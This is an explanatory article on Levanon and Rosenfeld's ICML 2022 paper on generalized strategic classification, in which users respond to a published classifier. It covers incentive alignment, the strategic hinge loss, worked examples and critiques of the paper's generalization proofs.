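# Levanon and Rosenfeld's "Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives" (ICML 2022)

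## Strategic classification and how the paper models users

*Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022), by Sagi Levanon and Nir Rosenfeld, is a machine-learning paper about classifying people who can react to the classifier. It grew out of Levanon's master's work at the Technion in Haifa, which Rosenfeld advised. Levanon presented the central argument in a thesis seminar that January, titled *Incentive-Aligned Strategic Classification*, and the two presented the finished paper in July in a talk at ICML, one of the field's largest conferences.

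Levanon and Rosenfeld mainly argue that earlier work took too narrow a view of what people want from a classifier. It assumed that everyone wants the positive prediction, such as an approved loan, whether or not they deserve it. Their model also allows for people who want other things. They pay most attention to tasks in which people and the organisation running the classifier both want the prediction to be correct. In such tasks, people's reactions can make the classifier more accurate.

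### The standard model

A person's *features*, written x, are a list of numbers describing them, such as income, length of credit history and number of open credit cards. The *label* y is the fact to predict, coded +1 or −1. For a lender, it is whether the applicant would repay. A *classifier* h predicts +1 or −1 from the features. A *linear* classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts +1 if the total is zero or more. With two features, a straight line called the decision boundary separates the two predictions. Classifiers are usually judged by *0/1 error*, the share of people whose prediction differs from their label, which counts all wrong predictions equally, however far they are from the boundary. Below, "the system" means the organisation that trains and runs the classifier, and "users" means the people it classifies.

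Ordinary training relies on new users resembling past ones, but they may stop doing so once they know the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that finds that the number of books in a household predicts a pupil's success. Parents who learn this can buy books to improve the prediction, even if nobody reads them. The paper models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the system publishes its classifier and each user then submits either the true features x or a changed version x', at a cost c(x, x'). The system can compute users' responses before choosing a classifier, provided it has their preferences and cost function.

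In the standard model a user with features x submits

**Δ(x; h) = the x' that maximises h(x') − c(x, x')**

This rule is the *response mapping*. Since h(x') is either −1 or +1, going from rejection to approval is worth 2, and nobody pays more than 2 for it. Users who already get +1 stay put, as do users for whom approval would cost too much. Everyone else makes the cheapest change that works, which for a typical distance-based cost lands them exactly on the decision boundary. (At a cost of exactly 2 the user is indifferent. Hardt and colleagues have her stay; Levanon and Rosenfeld have her move.)

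Suppose a bank looks at one number per applicant, and applicants at 10 or above would repay a loan while the rest would default. Raising the number by one unit lowers an applicant's utility by one, and getting a loan raises it by two. A cutoff of 10 makes no errors on unchanged data, but once the bank publishes it, every applicant between 8 and 10 moves up to 10 and gets a loan they will not repay. A bank that anticipates this publishes a cutoff of 12. Only applicants who started at 10 or above can reach 12 without losing more utility than the loan gives them, so the error returns to zero.

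In general, the system aims to choose the h with the lowest error on the features users will submit, that is, the lowest probability that h(Δ(x; h)) ≠ y. In the example, the bank's accuracy requires good applicants between 10 and 12 to spend effort to look better than they are. Researchers call this effort the social burden. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, proved that, within a broad class of assumptions about users' behaviour, the standard ones lead to classifiers that maximise this burden.

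In this model, the label y is fixed. Opening another credit card changes x but not how likely the applicant is to repay. Podimata (2025), in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, separates such gaming from genuine improvement, as when a borrower pays off old debt. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, study improvement directly, with applicants whose higher income makes them more likely to repay. Labels are fixed in Levanon and Rosenfeld's model too, so any benefit from users' responses cannot come from users becoming better borrowers or students.

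### What users know, want and do

Levanon and Rosenfeld object to the term h(x') in the formula because it gives every user the same preference, so a given prediction is good for everybody or bad for everybody. That assumption suits loans and admissions but not a recommender system, whose users gain when it suggests something they like and lose when it suggests something they don't. The term also treats every user as someone gaming the system, since the only reason to change one's features is to get +1, whatever the true label. In a later tutorial, *Strategic ML*, Rosenfeld (2024) drew the same distinction between classification "about" humans and classification "for" humans, which is offered to them as a service.

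*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) had already relaxed the assumption that every user wants the label +1. It gives each user a number r, which measures how much that user prefers +1 to −1 and can be negative. Its example is the early rules for who should get a COVID-19 test. People who could work from home or had paid leave wanted a test to learn whether they were ill. Some people on low incomes without leave wanted to avoid one for fear of losing pay, so r is negative for them.

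*Generalized strategic classification* goes further, and builds a user out of three modelling choices.

Besides the features, each user has *side information*, written z. It can be a preference, a hunch about their own label, or a set of past observations. The user never submits z and uses it only to decide how to respond.

The *perceived utility* ũ represents what the user wants. It gives the value the user expects from a prediction given z, and it can be any function.

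What the user does is weigh this perceived value against the cost of change and pick the best option:

**Δ(x, z; h) = the x' that maximises ũ(x', z; h) − c(x, x')**

The system's goal keeps its old form. It wants h(Δ(x, z; h)) to equal y as often as possible.

The tilde on ũ is there because a user's true utility can depend on facts she doesn't know. Suppose a user wants a correct prediction, worth +1 to her if right and −1 if wrong. To aim for one, she would have to know her own label, in which case she would have little need for the classifier. In the *noisy-label setting*, she has a guess ỹ that is wrong with probability ε, and she acts as though it were true. With ε = 0.1, one user in ten guesses wrong. If the classifier already predicts such a user's label correctly, she will think the prediction is wrong and accept a cost of up to 2 to change her features and get the incorrect prediction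 instead.

Users can also be wrong about the classifier. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied systems that keep their classifier secret, so users have to estimate it from other people's results. They simulated this with data from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, letting each borrower learn from contacts up to two steps away in the site's social network. Borrowers made the best choice they could given their estimates, but some estimates were wrong. One borrower would have got a loan on her true features but changed them needlessly because most of her neighbours had been rejected. Another changed hers and lost a loan she would otherwise have received. A third could have changed her features enough to be approved, but didn't because she overestimated how much she would have to change. More recently, *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026)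 lets the system choose what users know about the classifier as well as the classifier itself.

Jagadeesan and colleagues proposed a different kind of error in their *noisy response* model, where each user responds to the classifier's weights plus random noise, even if the rule is fully public. Fixing z and ũ in the general formula gives each of these cases.

| Case | Side information z | Perceived utility of submitting x' |
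|---|---|---|
| Standard (Hardt and colleagues) | None | h(x') |
| Adversarial: the user wants an error | The opposite of the true label, −y | −y · h(x') |
| General preferences (Sundaram and colleagues) | A number r, positive or negative | r if h(x') = +1, otherwise 0 |
| Noisy view of the classifier (Jagadeesan and colleagues) | A random error in the weights | The prediction for x' under the shifted weights |
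| Classifier estimated from examples (Ghalme and colleagues) | A sample of other people's features and predictions | The estimated classifier's prediction for x' |
| Noisy labels (Levanon and Rosenfeld) | A guess ỹ at one's own label, wrong with probability ε | ỹ · h(x') |
| Previous experience (Levanon and Rosenfeld) | Items the user has tried, and whether she liked each | The share of those items for which the system, given x', predicts her verdict correctly |

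The standard, adversarial and noisy-label rows differ only in a sign. In each, perceived utility is z · h(x') with z equal to +1 or −1, and the user moves toward the side given by z if the cost of moving is at most 2. In the noisy-label row, ε is the rate at which users guess their labels wrong, so they all push toward the correct prediction at ε = 0 and behave exactly like adversaries at ε = 1, even though they still want correct predictions. Sundaram and colleagues' r gives the strength of a user's preference as well as its direction, so a user with r = 5 will accept a cost of up to 5.

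The previous-experience setting differs from the others and best illustrates what the wider model adds, because no single preferred label could describe what a user wants. For example, a user of a shopping site might edit her profile until the site's predictions fit the items she has already tried, hoping that its predictions about new items will then fit too. In effect, she is solving a small learning problem in which her profile is what she learns.

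This generality makes training computationally harder. For linear classifiers and costs that depend only on the size and direction of the change, Sundaram and colleagues showed that minimising error on the training data is NP-hard under general preferences, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They found an efficient method for the case in which users with label −1 want +1 more than users with label +1 do. Users who want correct predictions have the reverse preferences, so the method does not cover them. This is one reason Levanon and Rosenfeld train with their strategic hinge loss, a substitute for 0/1 error.

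Of the three modelling choices, the last departs least from the standard model. Users may be ignorant or mistaken, but they still find the exact best response to what they believe. Jagadeesan and colleagues give reasons to doubt that users respond so precisely. If users respond perfectly to a published cutoff, the data should have a gap just below it and a cluster of users at it. US lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as the cutoff for prime loans, yet the distribution of scores in a 2003 dataset is smooth at that point. The generalized model can account for some of this smoothness by adding noise to z, which varies where users stop. It keeps other standard assumptions that Rosenfeld's tutorial lists as open to question, including that users respond independently and that the game lasts one round.

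### Who knows z, and when

Levanon and Rosenfeld assume that the system has z only for the users in its training data. Training examples are triples (x, z, y), where x contains the user's original features. Once the classifier is in use, each user knows her own z, but the system receives only x'.

The problem is strategic because z is hidden at that later stage. If users could report their guess ỹ directly, the system would add it to the features and train an ordinary classifier. In the model, the system can learn about the guess only through the user's decision to move or stay.

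The system needs z during training because scoring a candidate classifier requires predicting how each training user would change their features, and the response mapping takes z as an input. Without z, the system would have to infer users' beliefs from their behaviour. The training data contain no such behaviour because users have not yet responded to a classifier, so the system would have to deploy one, observe how users respond and retrain. Levanon and Rosenfeld deliberately limit their framework to ordinary supervised learning from a fixed dataset, so they assume that z is available.

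Ghalme and colleagues' results suggest how much accuracy depends on the system knowing how users will respond. They trained Hardt and colleagues' method on 70% of a dataset of 20,222 loan requests and tested it on held-out requests. When simulated applicants knew the classifier, and so responded as the system expected, accuracy was close to that of an ordinary classifier facing applicants who change nothing. When applicants had to estimate the classifier from a small sample, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points, because the system no longer knew how they would respond. With 4,096 examples per applicant, the loss was still about 4 points. They also proved that the usual kind of learning guarantees can be recovered when the system knows how users will respond, which Levanon and Rosenfeld assume it does.

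How easily a real system could obtain z depends on what z is. For previous experience, it may only have to record what each user has tried and liked. For noisy labels, it would ask training participants to guess their own labels and then find out the true ones, which is feasible in a paid study. The two cases of mistaken beliefs about the classifier are much harder, because the system would need the set of examples each person had seen or the random error in each person's belief.

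Another problem with asking people what they want is that they may lie. If a qualified applicant claimed to want a rejection, the system would expect her to change her features to get rejected, and would make approval easier to compensate. In *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026) study a related case, where users differ in how much they value a correct prediction and the system tries to prioritize those who value it most. If the system asks users for this value, they all report the highest one allowed. The paper instead proposes an auction among the training users, in which anyone who gets a correct prediction pays the lowest bid that would still have secured it. For common linear methods, the number of people who pay anything stays below a fixed bound however large the training set grows. Users seem to have less reason to lie about their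 guess at their own label than about how much they value accuracy, but Levanon and Rosenfeld's training method takes z as given and has no way to check it.

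## How to tell whether incentives align

Before training on users' responses, a system needs to know whether those responses can help it. Levanon and Rosenfeld turn this into a comparison of error rates. Their Definition 1 takes as given the population of users, the response mapping Δ and the set H of classifiers the system can choose from. The task is *incentive-aligned* if H contains a classifier h such that, for every h' in H,

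**P[h(Δ(x, z; h)) ≠ y] ≤ P[h'(x) ≠ y]**

The left side is the error of h on the features that responding users submit, and the right side is the error of h' on original features. The inequality must hold for every h', so h must do at least as well with responding users as the best classifier does with users who never respond.

A task counts as aligned if at least one such h exists. A system can still train badly, choose a different classifier and lose accuracy when users respond, so one classifier's failure doesn't prove that the task is misaligned.

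The inequality also leaves out what users want and what they give up to change their features. Levanon and Rosenfeld describe alignment informally as users' utility being close enough to the system's that strategic behaviour improves both, but the formal test covers only the system's utility. In the bank example, a cutoff of 10 makes no errors on unchanged data, and a cutoff of 12 makes none on applicants who respond. The loan task therefore satisfies Definition 1, even though every applicant wants a loan whether or not they would repay it.

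The same trick works much more widely. Suppose all users want +1, the cost is the distance moved, and the system uses linear classifiers with a constant term. Moving the boundary 2 units further away gives +1 to exactly the users who would have received it if nobody responded. The two sides of the inequality are then equal for any data. So the definition only separates cooperation from gaming when the inequality is strict, meaning that responses bring the error below anything the system could achieve without them.

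### The test for noisy labels

The noisy-label setting allows a strict improvement because users' guesses about their own labels contain information that the features lack. Levanon and Rosenfeld work out exactly when this improvement occurs.

They start from the *flipping cost* of a point, the cost of the cheapest change that would alter its prediction. A point is flippable if this cost is at most 2, the most that any user will pay. For a linear classifier with distance as the cost, the flippable points form a strip reaching 2 units to either side of the boundary. A user with guess ỹ can be in one of three positions:

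- The classifier already predicts ỹ, so she stays where she is.
- It predicts the opposite and her point is flippable, so she crosses the boundary and gets ỹ.
- It predicts the opposite and her point is too far away, so she stays and keeps h(x).

Every flippable user therefore ends up with the prediction she believes in, whether or not she had to move for it, and that prediction is wrong with probability ε. Everyone else keeps h(x). Adding up the errors gives

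**error = ε · P(flippable) + P(not flippable and h(x) ≠ y)**

According to Theorem 2, the system should encourage responses exactly when it learns an h for which this sum is no larger than the lowest error any classifier in H achieves on the original features. If such an h exists, the task is incentive-aligned.

There is a handy shortcut when h is also the best classifier for users who don't respond. The errors on points that can't flip then appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

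**ε ≤ P(h(x) ≠ y, given that x is flippable)**

Users near the boundary only have to know their own labels more accurately than the classifier predicts them. This condition is often easy to meet, since classifiers tend to be least reliable near their boundaries. It always holds when ε = 0.

The derivation assumes that users' guesses about their own labels are equally reliable everywhere. But users with borderline features may well be the least sure of their label. In that case, ε should be the error rate among flippable users, and a survey of the whole population could underestimate it.

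A separate question is whether the predictions are any use to users who already have a guess. Lemma 3 says that predictions are at least as accurate as guesses exactly when

**P(h(x) ≠ y, given that x is not flippable) ≤ ε**

Flippable users don't affect this comparison because their prediction always matches their guess. Only users far from the boundary can learn something from the prediction that they didn't already believe. Flippable users can still benefit if the system acts on the prediction, for instance by recommending the right item.

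### An example with four clusters

Levanon and Rosenfeld illustrate alignment with synthetic data in four clusters of equal size. Each user has two features, and only the first is informative. The clusters are centred at −5, −0.3, 0.3 and 5 on that feature, each with variance 0.5. Labels are +1 for 95% of users in the cluster at −5 and for everyone in the one at −0.3. They are −1 for everyone in the cluster at 0.3 and for 95% of users in the one at 5. The two inner clusters overlap heavily, while the outer ones are far from the rest.

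The calculations below apply the theorem to this distribution by hand. They use the paper's data, but Levanon and Rosenfeld do not report the results.

If nobody responds, the best linear rule puts the boundary at 0 and predicts +1 to its left. About 34% of users in each inner cluster fall on the wrong side, and 5% of users in each outer cluster have the unexpected label. The average error is about 19.3%.

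When users can respond, about half of them are flippable, because nearly everyone in the inner clusters is within 2 units of the boundary and almost nobody in the outer clusters is. The outer clusters still contribute 2.5 percentage points of error, and inner users are misclassified whenever their guesses are wrong. The total error is therefore about 0.025 + 0.5ε. At ε = 0.2 it is about 12.4%, well below 19.3%.

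With this boundary, responses help until ε reaches about 0.34, which matches the shortcut because the classifier's error rate among flippable users is also 34%. Predictions are more accurate than users' own guesses once ε is above about 0.05, the error rate in the outer clusters.

The limit of 0.34 is specific to the boundary at 0. Moving the boundary to about 1.4 keeps the task aligned up to about ε = 0.36. Users below −0.6 are then too far away to flip. Most of them have the label +1, which the classifier already predicts, so their bad guesses can no longer do any harm.

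These numbers fit an experiment in which Levanon and Rosenfeld trained classifiers with their strategic loss on 200 users and tested them on 5,000, for values of ε between 0 and 0.5, averaging over 30 runs. They compared the classifiers' accuracy with that of an ordinary classifier on users who don't respond, and with the accuracy of users' guesses, 1 − ε. Incentives aligned over most of the range, including the lowest values of ε, although users' guesses were more accurate than the predictions at those values.

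The experiment shows that incentives can align in a simple setting, but it provides little evidence of how common alignment is. The data suit the argument unusually well, because nearly all the users who are hard to classify are within reach of the boundary and the guesses are equally accurate everywhere. If the outer users always guessed correctly and the inner users were wrong 40% of the time, the average error rate of the guesses would still be 20%, but with the boundary at 0 the system's error would rise to about 22%, worse than if nobody had responded.

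### What users pay

Fewer errors may not leave users better off, because the moves that reduce errors are costly to users. To weigh accuracy against this cost, the table counts a correct prediction as 1, a wrong one as 0, and the cost of moving as half the distance. Each user's utility is then half its value in the noisy-label model, plus a constant, so users behave as before. The table keeps the boundary at 0 and compares users who respond with users who don't.

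| Rate of wrong guesses, ε | Error when users respond | Gain in accuracy | Average cost per user | Net change for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | +0.168 | 0.039 | +0.129 |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | +0.118 | 0.046 | +0.072 |
| 0.2 | 12.4% | +0.068 | 0.053 | +0.015 |
| 0.3 | 17.4% | +0.019 | 0.060 | −0.041 |
| 0.4 | 22.4% | −0.031 | 0.067 | −0.098 |

At ε = 0.3, accuracy rises by about 2 percentage points, so the task counts as aligned, but the average user spends about three times what the extra accuracy is worth. Users break even near ε = 0.23. Between that point and 0.34, users' responses raise accuracy but leave them worse off on average.

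Users in this model incur unnecessary costs partly because they treat their guesses as certain. A user who wants to switch her prediction will accept a cost of up to 1. If her guess is wrong 30% of the time and she has no other information, the switch is worth only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to her on average. Users who allowed for their own mistakes would move less and incur fewer unnecessary costs.

The burden of moving is also uneven. In the inner clusters, users with a correct guess move 0.16 units on average, counting those who stay put, while users with a wrong guess move 0.44. Most of the second group start on the correct side and move away from it. The average error rate doesn't measure this difference. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) makes a related point by treating accuracy as a measure of social welfare in which correct predictions are a scarce resource. Maximising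 accuracy determines how many users receive correct predictions, but not which users.

### Judging alignment by users' welfare

Concern about users' costs predates the generalized model. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) proved that accuracy and users' interests conflict in the standard model. They measure social burden as the average cost that people with a positive label would have to bear to ensure a positive prediction. They assume that looking more likely to have a positive label has a cost, which grows with the size of the improvement, and that looking less likely has none.

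Under these assumptions, every classifier amounts to a threshold on that likelihood. If nobody responds, the best threshold is 0.5. Once people respond, the institution may gain accuracy by raising the threshold, but any threshold more accurate than 0.5 also imposes a larger burden. Measuring users' average utility instead of the burden does not remove this trade-off. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If gaining a point costs everyone the same, a higher threshold therefore widens the gap in burden between the two groups.

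The proof assumes that everyone wants the positive prediction and that changing one's features never changes one's label. Levanon and Rosenfeld drop the first assumption, which allows both sides to gain in the first three rows of the table. Góis and colleagues, including Rosenfeld, keep the first assumption but let some features causally affect the outcome, as income affects repayment.

Their definition of alignment also differs. They compare two classifiers, one that an institution would choose if it believed nobody responds and one that it chooses when it anticipates responses correctly. Users respond in both cases. Incentives align if users' average utility, after costs, is at least as high under the second classifier. The bank example, which is aligned under Definition 1, is misaligned by this standard because raising the cutoff from 10 to 12 makes some applicants lose their loans and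 others put in more effort.

In Levanon and Rosenfeld's model, a user gains δ from a positive prediction but later loses δ₂ if it was false, as when someone gets a mortgage, defaults and loses the house. If δ₂ is zero, users are worse off when the institution starts to anticipate their responses, even though they can genuinely improve. The institution becomes more demanding, so it approves fewer people, and those who still change their features to get approved give up more utility to do so. The proof requires a flexible enough set of classifiers, an institution that cares only about errors, and people at every point from which moving to the boundary would be worthwhile. It also assumes that better causal features never make the good outcome less likely.

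Users can come out ahead if false positives hurt them enough. Alignment requires

**δ₂ > [C + δ · (P(TP→N) + P(FP→TN))] / [P(improve) + P(FP→TN)]**

Here C is the average increase in the cost of adapting. P(TP→N) is the share of people who go from a true positive to any negative prediction, and P(FP→TN) is the share who go from a false positive to a true negative. P(improve) is the share who previously got a false positive by gaming the classifier and now improve enough to deserve approval. The numerator is users' extra costs plus their lost approvals, and the denominator is the share of people who no longer get a false positive.

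Góis and colleagues work through a case with δ = 0.5. An institution that anticipates responses approves 75% of people and makes no errors, since everyone it approves has a good outcome. Half of those who adapt improve, while the other half would have had a good outcome anyway and adapt only to get approved. Users' average utility is 0.3125. An institution that expects no responses approves about 87%, but about 16% of all people are false positives, and users' average utility is roughly 0.38 − 0.16δ₂. Users therefore prefer the institution that anticipates responses once δ₂ exceeds about 0.43. Because this threshold is below δ, they can prefer the stricter institution even when a false positive is worth slightly more to them than a rejection. They do so because some of them keep their approval and avoid the later loss.

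The evidence beyond the proofs comes from simulations. In one set, Góis and colleagues took incomes and ages from a credit dataset but generated the hidden variable and the repayment outcomes themselves. Incentives again aligned once δ₂ was large enough. The simulations don't show whether real borrowers weigh a future default this heavily, and Góis and colleagues' definition depends on it.

Levanon and Rosenfeld's test can also be applied to the four clusters, though this is again arithmetic, not a published result. At ε = 0.3, a system that ignores users' responses puts its boundary at 0 and has an error rate of 17.4%. A system that anticipates them does best with a boundary near 1.2, which lowers the error rate to about 16.8%. But with that boundary, many more users in the inner clusters start on the side they don't want and have further to move, so the average cost rises from about 0.06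 to 0.11. The system gains about half a percentage point of accuracy, but the extra cost to users is roughly eight times what they gain from the improved accuracy.

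## How to train the classifier

Even when a task is incentive-aligned, the system has to find a classifier that makes good use of users' responses. Minimising 0/1 error directly is impractical, partly because the error changes only when somebody's prediction flips, so small changes to the weights usually don't show which direction is better. Levanon and Rosenfeld start from the *hinge loss*, a common substitute for 0/1 error when training linear classifiers, and show that it needs to be modified when users respond.

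### Why the usual loss fails

Write w·x + b for a linear classifier's score, the weighted sum of the features plus a constant. For an example with label y, the hinge loss is

**max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b)}**

The loss is zero if the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score falls short of that. Dividing the score by ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, gives the distance to the decision boundary. Training usually adds a penalty λ‖w‖², which favours small weights. The smaller the weights, the further a point must be from the boundary to score 1. If a line can separate the two labels, the penalty therefore pushes training towards the line with the largest *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. A wide margin helps the classifier label new users correctly, since they will be similar to the training users but not identical.

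The *naive hinge* replaces x with the features the user will submit. Users move no farther than they need to, so those who move stop on the boundary, where the score is zero. The margin is therefore zero if even one user moves.

Suppose four users have one feature each, at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and their labels are −1, +1, −1 and +1. Each knows her label, wants the classifier to predict it, and will move up to 2 units. No cutoff separates the labels before users move. After they move, any cutoff between −1 and 1 classifies everyone correctly, because the two middle users cross to the side they want. All these cutoffs have a margin of zero. With w fixed at 1, the total naive hinge loss is 2 for each of them, so training with it does not favor one over another.

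But a cutoff of 0 is better than one of 0.9, because it leaves both middle users with a full unit to spare. With a cutoff of 0.9, the user at −1 has to move 1.9 units, and a new user at −1.2 with the same label couldn't reach it.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* describes how the same problem affects training, which adjusts the weights by following the gradient of the loss. If the boundary shifts slightly, users who moved to the old boundary move to the new one instead. Their score is still zero and their loss still 1, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. Levanon and Rosenfeld also prove that, for a given set of features and labels, the number of classifiers tied at zero margin is greatest when every user wants her true label, so the naive hinge is least informative in the cooperative case.

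### The strategic hinge

The remedy is to work out where users will end up without computing their moves. Let z be the label a user wants, and leave out b for brevity. She gets z unless she starts on the other side of the boundary and more than 2 units away. Her final prediction is therefore the sign of w·x + 2z‖w‖, which is her original score plus the most she could gain by moving. Lemma 1 of the paper uses this to restate when the final prediction is correct. Ignoring ties, it is correct exactly when

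**y(w·x + 2z‖w‖) > 0**

The response mapping has dropped out. The condition uses only the original features, and compares them with a boundary shifted by 2 units according to what the user wants. Putting this expression into the hinge loss gives the *strategic hinge*:

**max{0, 1 − y(w·x + 2z‖w‖)}**

The table compares the two losses for a user with one feature, w = 1 and y = z = +1.

| Original feature | What the user does | Naive hinge | Strategic hinge |
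|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Stays, because the boundary is too far away | 4 | 2 |
| −1.5 | Moves to 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | Moves to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Stays, because she already gets +1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The naive hinge is flat between −2 and 0, and jumps from 1 to 3 just below −2. The strategic hinge has no jump and distinguishes a user who can barely reach the boundary from one who reaches it easily. In effect, it adds the unused part of each user's budget of 2 to her margin, or subtracts it if she wants the wrong label. A user at 2.5 with label +1 who wrongly believes it is −1 stays put and gets the right prediction, but her strategic hinge is 0.5 because the boundary was only half a unit beyond her reach.

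In the example with four users, the total strategic hinge loss with w = 1 equals the cutoff's distance from 0, so training sets the cutoff to 0.

The formula covers standard, adversarial and noisy-label users, who differ only in z. For standard users, the system can use a simpler method, which is to train an ordinary classifier on unchanged features and then raise its threshold, as in the bank example. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* that this method also works for another family of costs. It works because all standard users move in the same direction. Noisy-label users move in both directions, so no single shift can undo their responses, and a special loss is more necessary.

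### Other responses and other costs

For users with more complicated aims, Levanon and Rosenfeld redefine distance. The *strategic distance* d(x, z; w) is the distance from x to the nearest x' at which a user with the same z would end up with a different prediction. The definition measures distance between original features and uses responses only to determine outcomes. The general loss is

**max{0, 1 − y · h(Δ(x, z; h)) · d(x, z; w) · ‖w‖}**

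If each user wants a particular label and the cost is straight-line distance, the strategic distance is |w·x/‖w‖ + 2z|, and the general loss reduces to the strategic hinge above. The paper gives this formula for "norm costs" in general, but the correction is different for other ways of measuring cost.

For standard users, *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Elan Rosenfeld and Nir Rosenfeld, 2024) replaces 2‖w‖ with u‖w‖\*, where u is the furthest a user will move, measured in the norm that defines the cost. The *dual norm* ‖w‖\* is the most a user can add to her score per unit moved. With weights of 3 and 4 and straight-line distance, it is 5. If the cost instead adds up the changes to each feature, users do best to change only the second feature, and the dual norm is 4. Shrivastava and colleagues find that when each feature has its own price, users likewise change only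 the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price.

Without such a formula, each evaluation of the loss can involve solving further optimisation problems. This happens in the previous-experience setting, where users solve a learning problem of their own, and in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, where users know only a set of possible classifiers and move only if they can get +1 from all of them. That paper finds the general loss intractable and uses an approximation whose score correction depends on where the user starts. On a synthetic dataset, ordinary training reached 62.9% accuracy on responding users and the strategic hinge reached 88.4%. The new loss reached 99.2% with three classifiers in the set, though much of that gain came from the learner being able to keep users uncertain.

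### How the losses compare on synthetic data

Levanon and Rosenfeld compared the losses on three kinds of simulated users: standard users, adversarial users, and noisy-label users who always guess correctly. Each dataset had two clusters, one per label, with up to 50 users for training and 2,500 for testing. They averaged the results over 30 runs. As a benchmark, they also reported how an ordinary classifier performs on users who don't respond.

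In the three "easy" datasets, the cluster centres were 11 or 20 units apart. With all the training data, both the naive hinge and the strategic hinge came close to the best possible accuracy, but the strategic hinge got there with fewer examples and was more accurate at every training size. The "hard" dataset had standard users and centres only 4.5 units apart. There, the naive hinge fell short of the best possible accuracy even with all the data. It also did poorly on the training users, so the problem was optimisation rather than overfitting.

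Only the hard dataset really tests the zero-margin problem. Based on the published means and variances, well under 1% of users in the easy datasets have any reason to move when the boundary is in the best place. In the hard dataset, a boundary halfway between the clusters would let about 36% of users with label −1 cross it and get +1. The best boundary is 2 units closer to the +1 cluster, and about 36% of users with label +1 have to move to reach it.

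Only the four-cluster data has both users who want correct predictions and a boundary that many of them need to cross, but the experiment on that data leaves out the naive hinge.

The naive hinge in the experiment also differs from the one in the theory, because the paper smooths the response mapping during training to get usable gradients. Under the published formula, standard users within reach of the boundary cover only 50% to 73% of the distance to it, so they never land on it. For users who want −1, the formula as printed has a sign error that sends them away from the boundary. If the code has the same error, it put the naive hinge at a disadvantage in the noisy-label and adversarial tests. The derivation is therefore better support for the strategic hinge than this experiment.

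### How well training results carry over to new users

A low loss on training users is only useful if it carries over to new ones. Levanon and Rosenfeld bound the difference. Suppose there are n training users, no feature vector is longer than r, and training produces weights ŵ. For users who each want a particular label, the paper states that with probability at least 1 − δ

**error on new users ≤ average strategic hinge in training + 4r‖ŵ‖/√n + (1 + 2ρ‖ŵ‖) · √(2 ln(4‖ŵ‖/δ)/n)**

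where ρ = r + 2. Theorem 1, which covers every kind of user in the generalized model, has 8 in place of 4 and ρ = 2r. For noisy labels the paper gives ρ = r − 2 + 4ε, which would mean that the system needs less data when users guess more accurately.

The proofs rely on *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a set of classifiers can fit noise. To compute it, we assign a random sign, +1 or −1, to each training example, find the classifier whose scores best match the signs, and average how well they match over all possible sign assignments. A set that fits noise well is more likely to overfit.

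Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld found a mistake in the proof for users who want a particular label. The proof splits the complexity into one part from w·x and another from 2z‖w‖, then sets the second part to zero because random signs cancel on average. They cancel if w is fixed, but w is chosen after the signs are known. With one training example and weights of length at most B, the best choice for the second part is length B if the sign makes it positive and zero otherwise. The second part is then 2B or 0, with an average of B.

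Their repaired bound for standard users is

**error on new users ≤ average strategic hinge in training + [B(4X + u) + 3√ln(1/δ)]/√n**

X limits the size of the features, and B limits the size of the weights in both ordinary length and the dual norm. The missing part adds the term uB. With X = 10 and u = 2, it raises the first part of the numerator from 40B to 42B, a fairly minor change. The rate is still 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the gap. The repair also works if users want different labels, since it only needs the values of z to be fixed in the training data. However, it does not establish the claim that accurate guesses reduce the amount of data needed.

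In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) analyse 0/1 error directly and also find that learning with standard users converges at the same rate as ordinary learning. Their result holds even if the system draws a new classifier at random for each user.

The proof of the general Theorem 1 seems to have a separate and more serious gap, though this criticism comes from a reading of the proof and has not been published. The proof's first step removes the factor y · h(Δ(x, z; h)) from each term, reasoning that a random sign multiplied by +1 or −1 is still random. But h depends on w, and the expression takes the best w for each set of random signs, so the factor can depend on those signs.

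Suppose there are 100 users, each with a strategic distance of 1, and the weight vector w has length at most 1. If the classifiers can together produce every possible pattern of predictions, the best match is always 100. After the proof's first step, the average best match is at most 10. A later step has a similar problem, because it treats strategic distances as fixed although they also depend on w.

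The theorem may still be true. For users who want a particular label, the sign and the distance combine into w·x + 2z‖w‖, and the repaired argument applies. The two don't combine this way in the previous-experience setting, so the bound for that setting needs a new proof.

### Training gets harder when users cooperate

Levanon and Rosenfeld stress that a classifier can be trained on the strategic hinge with standard gradient methods. However, unlike the ordinary hinge loss, the strategic hinge isn't *convex*. A convex loss has no local minimum worse than the best one, so gradient methods can't get stuck in a bad one.

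Expanding the formula shows where the strategic hinge loses it:

**max{0, 1 − y(w·x) − 2zy‖w‖}**

If a user wants the wrong label, zy = −1 and the formula adds 2‖w‖, which keeps the loss convex because ‖w‖ is a convex function of w. If she wants the right label, zy = +1 and the formula subtracts 2‖w‖, so the loss is generally not convex. For example, a user at x = 0 with y = z = +1 has a loss of 0 at w = −0.5 and w = 0.5, but a loss of 1 at w = 0.

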